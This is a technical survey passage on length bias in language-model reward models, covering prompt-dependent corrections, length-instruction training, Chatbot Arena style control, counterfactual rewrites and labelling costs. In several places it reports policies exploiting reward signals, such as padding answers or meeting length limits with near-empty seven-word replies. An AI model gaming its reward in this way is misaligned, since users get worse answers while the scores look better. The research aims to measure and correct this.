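Label balancing, ODIN and fitted curves are all meant to remove the relation between reward and length. Some researchers think this is the wrong goal. A user who asks how a mortgage works usually wants several paragraphs, so a reward model that ignores length may also predict people's preferences poorly.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) note that reward models often become less accurate after a correction for length. They blame this on treating length the same way for every question. In their view, a question that includes "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a long, detailed answer, while "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" calls for a short, direct one.

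The objection is stronger against some corrections than others, depending on what each is meant to achieve. A reward can give no weight to length itself and still give full credit for what a long answer contains.

### Three targets for a correction

Researchers who say that reward should not depend on length can mean two things. Zero correlation means that longer answers score no higher than shorter ones across a collection. Zero effect at fixed content means that b = 0 in the small model, so adding words without adding content leaves the score unchanged. ODIN and the curve fitted by Huang and colleagues are designed to produce zero correlation. Fein and colleagues use padded mathematics answers to test for zero effect at fixed content. Bu and colleagues instead want b to vary with the prompt.

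An invented dataset shows how these targets differ. Half the requests ask for the capital of Australia, and half ask for a full explanation of how vaccines work. Each request has a short answer and one that is 100 tokens longer. The extra tokens add nothing to "Canberra", but they improve the explanation by 0.6 units of content, so the longer answers are better by 0.3 on average. For the longer answers to score no higher than the short ones on average, the reward has to subtract 0.3 per 100 tokens.

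That penalty works well for the question about the capital, since "Canberra" now beats its padded version. For the explanation, it cuts the better answer's lead from 0.6 to 0.3. If the extra 100 tokens had improved the explanation by only 0.2, the shorter, worse answer would win.

If length has no effect on the reward when content is fixed, the longer explanation keeps its full lead of 0.6. But "Canberra" and its padded version also get the same reward, so the reward doesn't encourage brevity when the user wants one word.

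A request that states a length is a problem for both targets. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of vaccines in 50 words, and two answers make the same points, one in 50 words and the other in 150. With b = 0 they tie, although the longer one ignored the instruction. Counting instruction-following as part of the content doesn't help much, because changing the length would then change the content too. A penalty of 0.3 per 100 tokens favors the 50-word answer, but it would favor that answer just as much if the user had asked for 150 words.

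A length effect that depends on the prompt can handle all three requests. It can be negative for the request about the capital and zero for the explanation. For the 50-word request, the reward has to be highest near 50 words and lower on either side, so a single slope can't represent it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the reward model has to learn how much length should count for each kind of request from comparisons in which longer responses usually also have more content.

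### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

Bu and colleagues start from ODIN's separate quality and length heads. Instead of discarding the length head after training, they keep it and add a third head, which reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score.

The main loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on this combined reward. Three further terms keep the parts separate:

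- Each of the two scores must also predict the labels by itself.
- As in ODIN, the quality score should have no correlation with length and the length score a high one.
- The weights of the two heads should be orthogonal, so that they read different directions in the model's internal representation.

Because the length score is trained to rise with length, w mostly sets how steeply the reward rises or falls as a response gets longer. It could favor short answers when the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, but it is poorly suited to a request for exactly 50 words, where both shorter and longer responses are worse.

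The researchers trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model based on Llama 2. They split the test pairs into a "length-sensitive" group, in which people chose the longer answer, and a "length-neutral" group, in which they chose the shorter one. A failure means the reward model preferred the answer people had rejected.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-sensitive pairs | Failures, length-neutral pairs |
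|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Label balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Bu and colleagues | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The new method has the highest accuracy, and its overall correlation with length is closest to zero, which is compatible with a prompt-dependent effect.

Bu and colleagues called a pair length-sensitive if the longer answer won and length-neutral if the shorter one won, regardless of what the question needed. If the longer answer about garlic won because the shorter one was wrong, the pair counts as length-sensitive, even though they use that question as an example of one that needs a short answer. A rule that always picked the longer answer would never fail on length-sensitive pairs and would always fail on length-neutral ones. A change in the two failure rates may therefore only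 show that a reward model now leans less towards long answers.

Averaging the two failure rates removes most of this effect, since a rule based only on which answer is longer averages 50%. The averages are 41.8% for the ordinary model, 40.8% for balancing, 42.1% for ODIN and 38.5% for the new method. The new method therefore seems somewhat better at telling good answers from bad ones, and not just more moderate in its preference for length. It is less clear whether the prompt head is responsible, because the method also differs from ODIN in its training losses.

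The researchers sought more direct evidence that the prompt matters by using answers from Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, measured the reward model's accuracy, and then did the reverse. The gap between the two accuracies shows how much the model relies on length. Across forums, this gap followed the correlation between people's ratings and length more closely under the new method than under ODIN. But the test covered only four forums, and people's ratings may rise with length because the longer answers on a forum are better. The gap is also an absolute value, so a penalty for length looks the same as a reward for it.

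Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. They used GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. That policy's answers averaged 261 tokens.

| Policy | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Label balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
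| Bu and colleagues | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The new policy won more often than it lost against ordinary training, with answers about 13% shorter, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain its lead. That preference could explain some of its advantage over ODIN, whose answers were even shorter. On length-neutral questions, both policies had win rates 8 percentage points above their loss rates. On length-sensitive questions, the new policy won 40% and lost 30%, while ODIN's won 26% and lost 40%.

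The evidence for an accuracy gain over the ordinary reward model is weak. The gain on WebGPT is only one point, and even with 2,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about one point. The ordinary model was more accurate in three of four further tests.

| Test | Ordinary | Label balancing | ODIN | Bu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue data | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
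| Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B as the base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B as the base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

The method beat both other corrections in every test. But accuracy on human labels doesn't establish whether the length preference it kept was legitimate, because copying labelers' preference for length itself also makes a reward model more accurate.

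### Learning from explicit length instructions

Users sometimes state the length they want, which removes the need to guess. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such instructions to teach a reward model when length should count.

They first found that ordinary reward models hardly use the prompt. They trained six models on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-ranked conversations, and then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy was between 58% and 65%, about the same as with the real prompts. With empty or randomly swapped prompts, the models still made the same choice in more than 85% of pairs. A reward model that hardly uses the prompt can't adjust how much it rewards length to suit the prompt. The models were also close to chance when an instruction set a word limit and only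 one of two otherwise equivalent answers met it.

A method called LIFT adds a limit such as "150 words or less" to the prompts in the preference pairs, and swaps the labels when only the rejected answer meets it. Cai and colleagues later extended LIFT to minimum lengths and found that reward models learned the limits quickly but gave less weight to content. One policy trained on such data with DPO met nearly 99% of the limits, which averaged 180 words, by writing answers of about 7 words. It won 0.25% of comparisons with its starting model.

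Their own method keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. Suppose a chosen answer has 120 words. The reward model has to score it higher under the original request than under the same request with "80 words or less" added, because the answer breaks that limit. For a rejected answer of 200 words, the added limit might be "250 words or less". The answer obeys it, and the reward model has to score the answer higher with the limit than without it. In both cases the loss is

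−log σ(r(better-fitting prompt, answer) − r(other prompt, answer)).

Both sides of each pair have the same answer, with the same content and length, so they differ only in how well the answer fits the instruction. The reward model trains on these pairs together with the original ones.

Both kinds of pair are necessary. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, the reward model learned to either lower or raise the score whenever the prompt set a length limit. Accuracy on length instructions then fell to between 33% and 46%, worse than guessing.

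The test of whether the method also reduces length bias used answers that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer in each pair was shorter in one version and longer in the other. Twenty volunteers, each judging ten pairs, agreed with 90.5% of the labels. On this test, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the new method 70% to 73%. The new reward models also followed length instructions in 85% to 93% of cases.

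It isn't obvious why the method should reduce length bias on requests that state no length. In the small model, comparisons between two prompts for the same answer provide no evidence about b. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to detect length explicitly is less likely to rely on it by accident. Alternatively, the new pairs may force the model to use the prompt, which it can otherwise largely ignore.

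The volunteers had instructions to judge meaning and ignore length. Cai and colleagues also consider it ideal for short and long rewrites to receive the same reward. They therefore accept that, for ordinary requests, length should have no effect when the content is fixed, and they let it count only when the user mentions it. This exception is narrower than the one Bu and colleagues want, and easier to defend, because the user states the preference in the prompt.

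The policies trained with this method wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons. With PPO and reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training won 40% of comparisons against the starting model with answers of 597 words, ODIN won 45% with 336 words, and the new method won 49% with 277 words. However, the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to consider conciseness and avoid redundancy, so some of the advantage may come from brevity alone. With a version of the method for DPO, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 64%, compared with 43% for ordinary DPO, and its answers were only about a sixth shorter. In a separate test that set maximum lengths, it stayed within every limit and still won 65% of comparisons.

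### Whether people like length or what comes with it

The case for keeping a positive b on ordinary requests depends on whether people like length itself. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that they mostly like information. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

- Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length.
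- Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

Both parts count as content in the small model. The split has no separate term for length, so using it means claiming that b is zero once information is counted as content.

One test used three copies of the same GPT-4 answer in a row, which added length but no information. The tripled answer won less than half the time against the original reference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67% for those averaging 913. But the judge in these tests was a language model, and three copies of an answer look like a malfunction, which people might dislike more than ordinary padding.

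Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare answers. They compared each answer with AlpacaEval's standard reference, which averages 364 words, and with a reference from the same 200-word length range as the answer. The last column below is an estimate from GPT-4's judgements, adjusted for length.

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate, standard reference | Human win rate, reference of similar length | Length-adjusted estimate |
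|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

Matching the lengths moved every human win rate towards 50%, so something that comes with length clearly affects people's choices. The comparison can't separate the effect of extra information from that of extra words, because a detailed answer has more of both. Matching made little difference for concise answers by Llama 3 70B, which won 5.7% of comparisons against the standard reference and 7.2% against one of similar length. Their shortness was therefore not the main reason they lost.

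The length-adjusted estimate comes from the method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the source of many win rates described as length-adjusted. The method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the length difference and other features, then sets the length difference to zero. Hu and colleagues call this kind of adjustment unreliable because it gave concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, far from the 10.8% that people gave them. This criticism is partly unfair because the method estimates the win rate at equal length, where the human figure was 29.6%, so the error is about 6 points, not 24. For Llama 3 70B's concise answers, though, the estimate was 25.7% and the human figure at similar length was 7.2%.

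The adjustment also provides indirect evidence about people. It raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, even though the Arena votes were not adjusted for length. This suggests that the language-model judge had liked length more than the voters did. (*PARIKSHA* found a small difference in the opposite direction.)

#### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena has far more human votes than any of these experiments. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much length influences them. The Arena ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry formula in which every model has a strength. Style control adds a term for length:

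log-odds(A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The length term divides the difference in length by the total length, so it measures relative difference. It is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Similar terms cover headers, lists and bold type, and the researchers rescale all the terms to make their coefficients comparable.

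Length was the dominant style factor. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and emotional tone to the style factors. The coefficient for length was 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. If one unit is a standard deviation, that much extra length raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 56%.

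γ probably overstates people's b, how much they like length itself, because the regression accounts for the average strength of each model but not the content of each answer. When a model writes more than usual because a question needs careful reasoning, and the answer is better for it, the regression attributes the improvement to length. Li and colleagues give a similar example and say that their analysis is observational. They hoped to run randomised trials of length, which would be a much better test.

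Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

The same regression found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may have missed another cause. For example, slower answers may be better. Unmeasured quality could make users appear to prefer longer answers in the same way.

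Experiments that try to hold content fixed show less preference for length than the rankings do. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges chose the lengthened version only about a third of the time. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study favoured longer answers, but those answers may have contained more analysis. On this evidence, people mostly like what long answers contain, and for ordinary requests, zero effect at fixed content is a better default than a positive b. Requests that state a length are a clear exception. Questions with one-word answers are probably another, although none of these studies tests them separately.

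A reward model can still reasonably use length as a clue to content when it only ranks existing answers. This is riskier when its scores train a policy, which can learn to pad its answers. Bu and colleagues' policy wrote longer answers than its starting model (228 tokens against 198), but it is unclear how much of the increase was useful.

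## Does a rewritten answer differ only in length?

A reward that ignores length at fixed content is only a workable goal if someone can change an answer's length without changing its content. Wang and colleagues doubted this enough to design a method that needs no rewriting. Those who train on counterfactual pairs think a language model can do it well enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. An answer divides into content and length.
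2. A rewriter can change one and leave the other alone.
3. The label on the new pair is right.

Kim and colleagues assume close versions of all three, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that the method depends on cleanly separating content from length. They treat two answers as having the same content if they convey the same meaning, even if they differ in tone, redundancy or structure. This definition works for filler but not for some other kinds of text.

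### Four hard cases

A rewriter can pad a ten-line proof with remarks and leave its content unchanged, but cutting it to five lines usually removes a step the reader needs. For proofs, then, the first premise may hold only for longer rewrites. Kim and colleagues' flip test counts both padded and trimmed versions, so when a trimmed proof loses, the cause may be the missing step rather than the shorter length.

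Cutting a caveat makes an answer both shorter and more confident. Cutting "unless you have kidney disease" clearly changes the content. Changing "this will probably work" to "this works" is harder to classify, and a check for changes in meaning might count it as only a change of tone. Reward models can be sensitive to such changes, since Fein and colleagues found that hedging lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points. Suppose trimming an answer lowers its score by 0.6 points because it is shorter but raises it by 0.4 because it sounds more certain. The measured effect of length would then be 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

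An example added for clarity is a problem for the third premise. A definition of opportunity cost followed by a short story about a wasted evening contains no more claims than the definition alone, so the two versions could be judged to have the same content. An economist might call them a tie, but a beginner would have good reason to prefer the longer one. For the beginner, it would be wrong to label the pair a tie or to label the shorter version as better.

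Code is the easiest of the four to check, because a developer can run the same tests on both versions. But tests miss some differences that matter. Comments and descriptive variable names make a program longer and easier to maintain, but they don't affect the test results. A rewriter can also save two lines by deleting the code that handles an empty list, and the program will still pass if no test uses an empty list.

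Repeated sentences and empty introductions cause none of these problems. Pairs that differ only in such filler are good evidence that filler should earn no reward, but weaker evidence about length in general, because most of the length in real answers comes from steps, caveats and examples.

### Rewriting the rewrite

A language model asked to make one simple change to an answer tends to make others too. To correct for this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this correction for their test pairs but not for their training pairs.

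One of their examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and has typos in about 30% of its words. When they asked GPT-4o to rewrite it so that it didn't begin with a vowel, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the clean version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect.

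For length, let R be the reward and let Re(y, long) be the result of asking for a longer version of answer y. The estimated effect of length is

- R(Re(y, long)) − R(Re(Re(y, long), short)) if y was short,
- R(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − R(Re(y, short)) if y was long.

RATE averages these differences over many answers. It can also average them separately for short and long originals, because lengthening short answers and shortening long ones may have different effects.

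The correction can reverse the sign of the result. One short answer explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the original 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the re-shortened version 0.138. With one rewrite, length appears to add 0.013. With two, it appears to subtract 0.011. (Part of the reversal may have another cause: the longer version kept a leftover piece of a web link, which the last version dropped.)

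Reber and colleagues also publish ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen forum answers, four originally short and four originally long. The table shows how much higher the longer version scored than the shorter one, on average.

| | Originally short | Originally long |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Lengthening the short answers raised their scores by 0.029, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. The rest of the gain probably came from GPT-4o tidying up casual writing. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how a single rewrite can make the bias look much larger.

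#### Tests of the correction

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they had a good idea of the right answer. In the first test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and varied how many words had typos. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. Yet the more typos they added, the more an initial vowel appeared to lower the score, both when they compared average scores of the original reviews and when they used a single rewrite. RATE's estimate of this effect stayed near zero.

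The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because a review's length should have little effect on whether it is classified as positive. The researchers selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, ranging from a set with no relation between length and sentiment to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The estimate from simply comparing averages changed greatly with the selection. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but became steadily more negative as the relation strengthened, while RATE's estimate barely changed.

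They then applied RATE to leading reward models and estimated much smaller effects of length than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a fair criticism of studies that only correlate scores with length, because longer answers often contain more. But some bias remains, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found a clear gap between reward models and people even with this correction.

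Reber and colleagues also compared FsfairX with the model that Park and colleagues trained to correct its biases. RATE showed less improvement on length than the simple comparison did, and it suggested that the newer model might have started to penalise complexity.

#### When the errors do not cancel

The proof that RATE gives the right average depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes whether it lengthens or shortens an answer. GPT-4o corrects typos in both cases, so that change cancels. But it may add examples when lengthening and remove caveats when shortening, and those changes would not cancel.

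Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer rewrite's score rises by 0.2 from padding, 0.4 from tidier formatting and 0.3 from a helpful example. Shortening it again removes the padding and the example but keeps the formatting, so the two rewrites differ by 0.5. That difference is RATE's estimate. It excludes the effect of formatting but still includes the 0.3 from the example, so it is more than twice the effect of padding.

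Whether this counts as an error depends on what "length" means. Reber and colleagues point out that changing the instructions changes which attribute the rewrites vary. Their instruction is to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, so RATE measures the effect of whatever changes GPT-4o consistently makes in response. Those changes may be a reasonable definition of verbosity in language models, but their effect isn't the same as the effect of adding words while keeping the content fixed.

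The second assumption is that unintended changes add the same amount to the reward regardless of length. It fails if, for instance, tidy formatting raises the reward more for a long answer than for a short one. Then, even if both rewrites are equally tidy, the formatting adds more to the longer one's reward.

### Earlier experiments with edited text

Researchers tried similar edits on text classifiers before anyone applied them to reward models. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. If two reviews of a romantic comedy differ only in the opinions expressed, a classifier can't learn from them that the word "romantic" means a review is positive.

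They trained several classifiers, including a support vector machine (SVM) that used word frequencies, and BERT, an early pretrained language model. The table shows their accuracy on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
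| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on edited ones. Replacing half of the larger training set with edited reviews fixed this and lowered accuracy on the original reviews by less than two points. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, it also raised BERT's accuracy on text from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

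Later results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, on three sets: 8,300 pairs, most of them edited; 8,300 ordinary pairs; and the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited.

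The model trained on the edited pairs did no better on sentences from other sources than the model trained on an ordinary set of the same size, though it did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. One reason may be that the two texts in an edited pair share most of their wording. The edited set had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, and the ordinary set had 60,200. The model trained on edited pairs did worse than both of the others on a test that added an irrelevant phrase containing "not" to every example.

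#### How edits can make a classifier worse

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a positive film review praises both the acting and the plot, and workers make it negative by changing only the comments on acting. The negative version still praises the plot, so in the combined data, praise for the plot is as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. A classifier therefore learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore "romantic".

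They prove this for a simple linear model. In one symmetrical case, where the genuine and spurious features are equally strong overall, adding edited examples makes the model worse if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

To test the idea, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced individual words, and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, training with word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

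With the number of examples held at 1,400, accuracy on sentences from other sources rose with the number of edit types. Collecting more edits helped less, and above about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better than edited data.

Joshi and He also explain the trouble with "not". Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so the edited data linked negation with contradiction even more strongly than the original data did. On examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

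#### Whether the objection applies to length

Bharadwaj, Joshi and colleagues reply that general-purpose edits may lack variety, but their own edits target specific biases. Huang, Liu and Bowman had likewise suggested that experts could guide workers towards particular shortcuts.

The reply answers the first part of the objection. A rewrite aimed at length changes a feature that should not affect the label, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' workers changed the features that should determine it, which nobody could list in full. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pad a losing answer, the winner still has better content, so all the differences in content still predict the label.

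Comparisons also protect unedited features better than classification does. If two answers give the same praise to a plot, the praise adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the pair provides no evidence about the praise's value. In classification, an edited film review that keeps the praise provides evidence that the praise doesn't predict the label.

Kim and colleagues' other kind of pair carries more risk because it keeps length fixed and degrades the content. The rewriter mostly removes details or swaps facts, so a reward model could learn to detect those faults but miss bad reasoning. This may be one reason their corrected models did little better than chance on benchmarks.

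Edits that target length can still introduce a shortcut of their own, as Joshi and He found with negation. If GPT-4o usually pads an answer with "it is important to note", and the padded answer is always labeled worse, the reward model may learn to penalize that phrase. It would then pass a test that uses GPT-4o's padding but still reward answers padded with repetition. Training on some kinds of padding and testing on others would detect this.

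### Checking the rewritten pairs

A high pass rate on an automatic filter is little reassurance. Kim and colleagues' classifier rejected less than 1% of their variants, while Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of their data after three other workers checked each edited sentence pair. The tasks differ, but the gap is a reason to test a filter before trusting it. A developer can deliberately delete caveats, change numbers and remove proof steps in some answers, then count how many of these the filter catches.

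A natural language inference model may filter rewrites better than a single similarity score if it checks whether each version implies the other. A shortened answer that drops a caveat makes a stronger claim, which the original does not imply. If the answer drops a detail instead, it still follows from the original but no longer implies it. When a longer version adds an example, the original may not imply that example. This method would miss many changes of tone.

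To check whether a rewrite kept the same content, human reviewers should list anything that one version has and the other lacks. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead asked people which version they preferred, or whether the two tied, and why. This measures preferences but doesn't directly establish whether the content stayed the same. The sample also has to be fairly large, since finding no faults in 100 randomly chosen pairs is still compatible with a fault rate of about 3%.

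Reading some of the output can reveal errors that no one thought to test for. Reber and colleagues found that when the text to be rewritten was a question, GPT-4o often answered it. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it gave an answer that described the clothes as "frustratingly square".

Developers can also measure other features, such as hedges, numbers, examples, list items and reading difficulty, before and after the rewrite. They should do this separately for lengthening and shortening. If both remove typos, comparing two rewrites will cancel that effect, but if only shortening removes hedges, the comparison will still include the effect of removing them.

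A reward model may learn to recognise rewritten text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original film reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was not an obvious shortcut for predicting sentiment in their data, because both sets contained positive and negative reviews. The risk is greater in preference pairs where only the losing answer comes from the rewriter. If a classifier can identify those answers, the developer can pass the winning answers through the same rewriter or add pairs in which the rewritten answer wins.

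## What each approach costs

Most of what makes preference data trustworthy takes people's time, including checking rewritten answers. A post-hoc correction takes much less time. Fein and colleagues, for instance, describe their method as using "minimal labeled data". To compare the approaches' costs, a team needs to know the price of a human judgement, how many judgements each task takes, and what share of the labels go unused.

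### The price of a human judgement

Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, $1.00 per comparison. Each comparison took three to four minutes, including writing a short reason, a rate the researchers reported as $15 an hour. Three people judged each pair, so judging 100 pairs for one feature cost $300, before any fee the site charges.

For length, the three judges often disagreed. The researchers' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and the length pairs averaged 71.9%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The judges still preferred the shorter version overall, so we can learn from an average over many pairs even though we learn little about any one pair from three votes. To measure a bias, it is therefore better to collect one judgement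 on each of three pairs than three judgements on the same pair.

Large datasets need far more judgements. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five judging each of 40,476 pairs. That is at least 121,000 judgements, or $121,000 at the Prolific rate. The true cost was probably higher, because many annotators needed a relevant degree, programming experience or fluency in a particular language, and the researchers discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly. Annotators also had to read each conversation and its two answers, which average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, and take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

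Despite this care, the resulting reward models still favored longer answers. On RM-Bench, the model trained on the 32,413 English-language pairs chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was verbose. For a model trained on the 8,063 pairs in other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets had different annotators and prompts, so it is unclear why the smaller one produced less bias.

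Teams also pay for judgements they don't use. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 pairs with four judgements each, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the subject. After overlong texts were removed, 26.3% of the judgements were ties, which the study leaves out of training. At $1.00 per judgement, each usable one costs $1.36. Discarding ties is especially wasteful in work on length, because a tie between two answers with the same content is evidence that b is close to zero.

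### Letting models do most of the labelling

A team can save money by having language models label most pairs and people label the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathering 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, where they judged some of the pairs. That stage covered fewer than 3% of the 40 million.

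That stage has eight rounds. In each round, the researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on pairs that people have verified. Let p be the probability the reward model gives to a pair's verified label. If p is 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight similar unlabelled pairs. Otherwise they retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 brings in four pairs and p = 0.95 brings in one. Several language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt.

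The second stage involves no people. If the current reward model's preference matches a pair's existing label, the pair stays as it is, and language models judge the others. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provides a further check. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling.

In a test of one round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding human-verified examples to the models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone.

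A second test compared different working conditions for annotators, starting from a score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, which is within the variation between data subsets. It rose by 1.1 when they also had model-written notes on what the request called for, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. Quick human labels may therefore be worth little even at a low price.

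Liu and colleagues also measured how often each method reproduced the human-verified labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

These figures probably make the combined methods look better than they are, because the people who made the verified labels had used language-model tools and the examples in the prompt came from the same verified collection.

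The trained models remain accurate when style is misleading. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 86.5%, while the best earlier model in the comparison scored 62.8%. But Fein and colleagues found that the same model gave lower scores to padded answers in mathematics, so even curation on this scale can leave a bias against length.

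The procedure for choosing pairs looks for similar conversations and similar notes about the request. It was not designed for length and ignores the answers. If the reward model makes a mistake because the losing answer is long, the search finds more pairs on the same subject, whatever the length of their answers. The researchers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, whereas a preference for length probably matters most on subjective ones. For a length bias, it would make more sense to send people only the pairs whose winner changes when a model pads or trims an answer. The winner changed in 47% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues tested, so on similar data this selection would roughly halve the human work.

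### Labels lost to balancing

Label balancing needs no new judgements, but it discards old ones. Suppose the longer answer wins a share p of the pairs, and p is more than half. The shorter answer wins a share 1 − p, and balancing can keep only as many wins for the longer answer. The share of labels kept is therefore at most

2 × (1 − p).

If annotators prefer the longer response in a fraction p of pairs, balancing the data by discarding pairs keeps 2(1 − p) of them. This is 80% at p = 0.60 and 74% at p = 0.631, the highest figure in Singhal and colleagues' datasets. With 10,000 pairs at $1.00 each, balancing at p = 0.631 discards $2,620 worth of labels.

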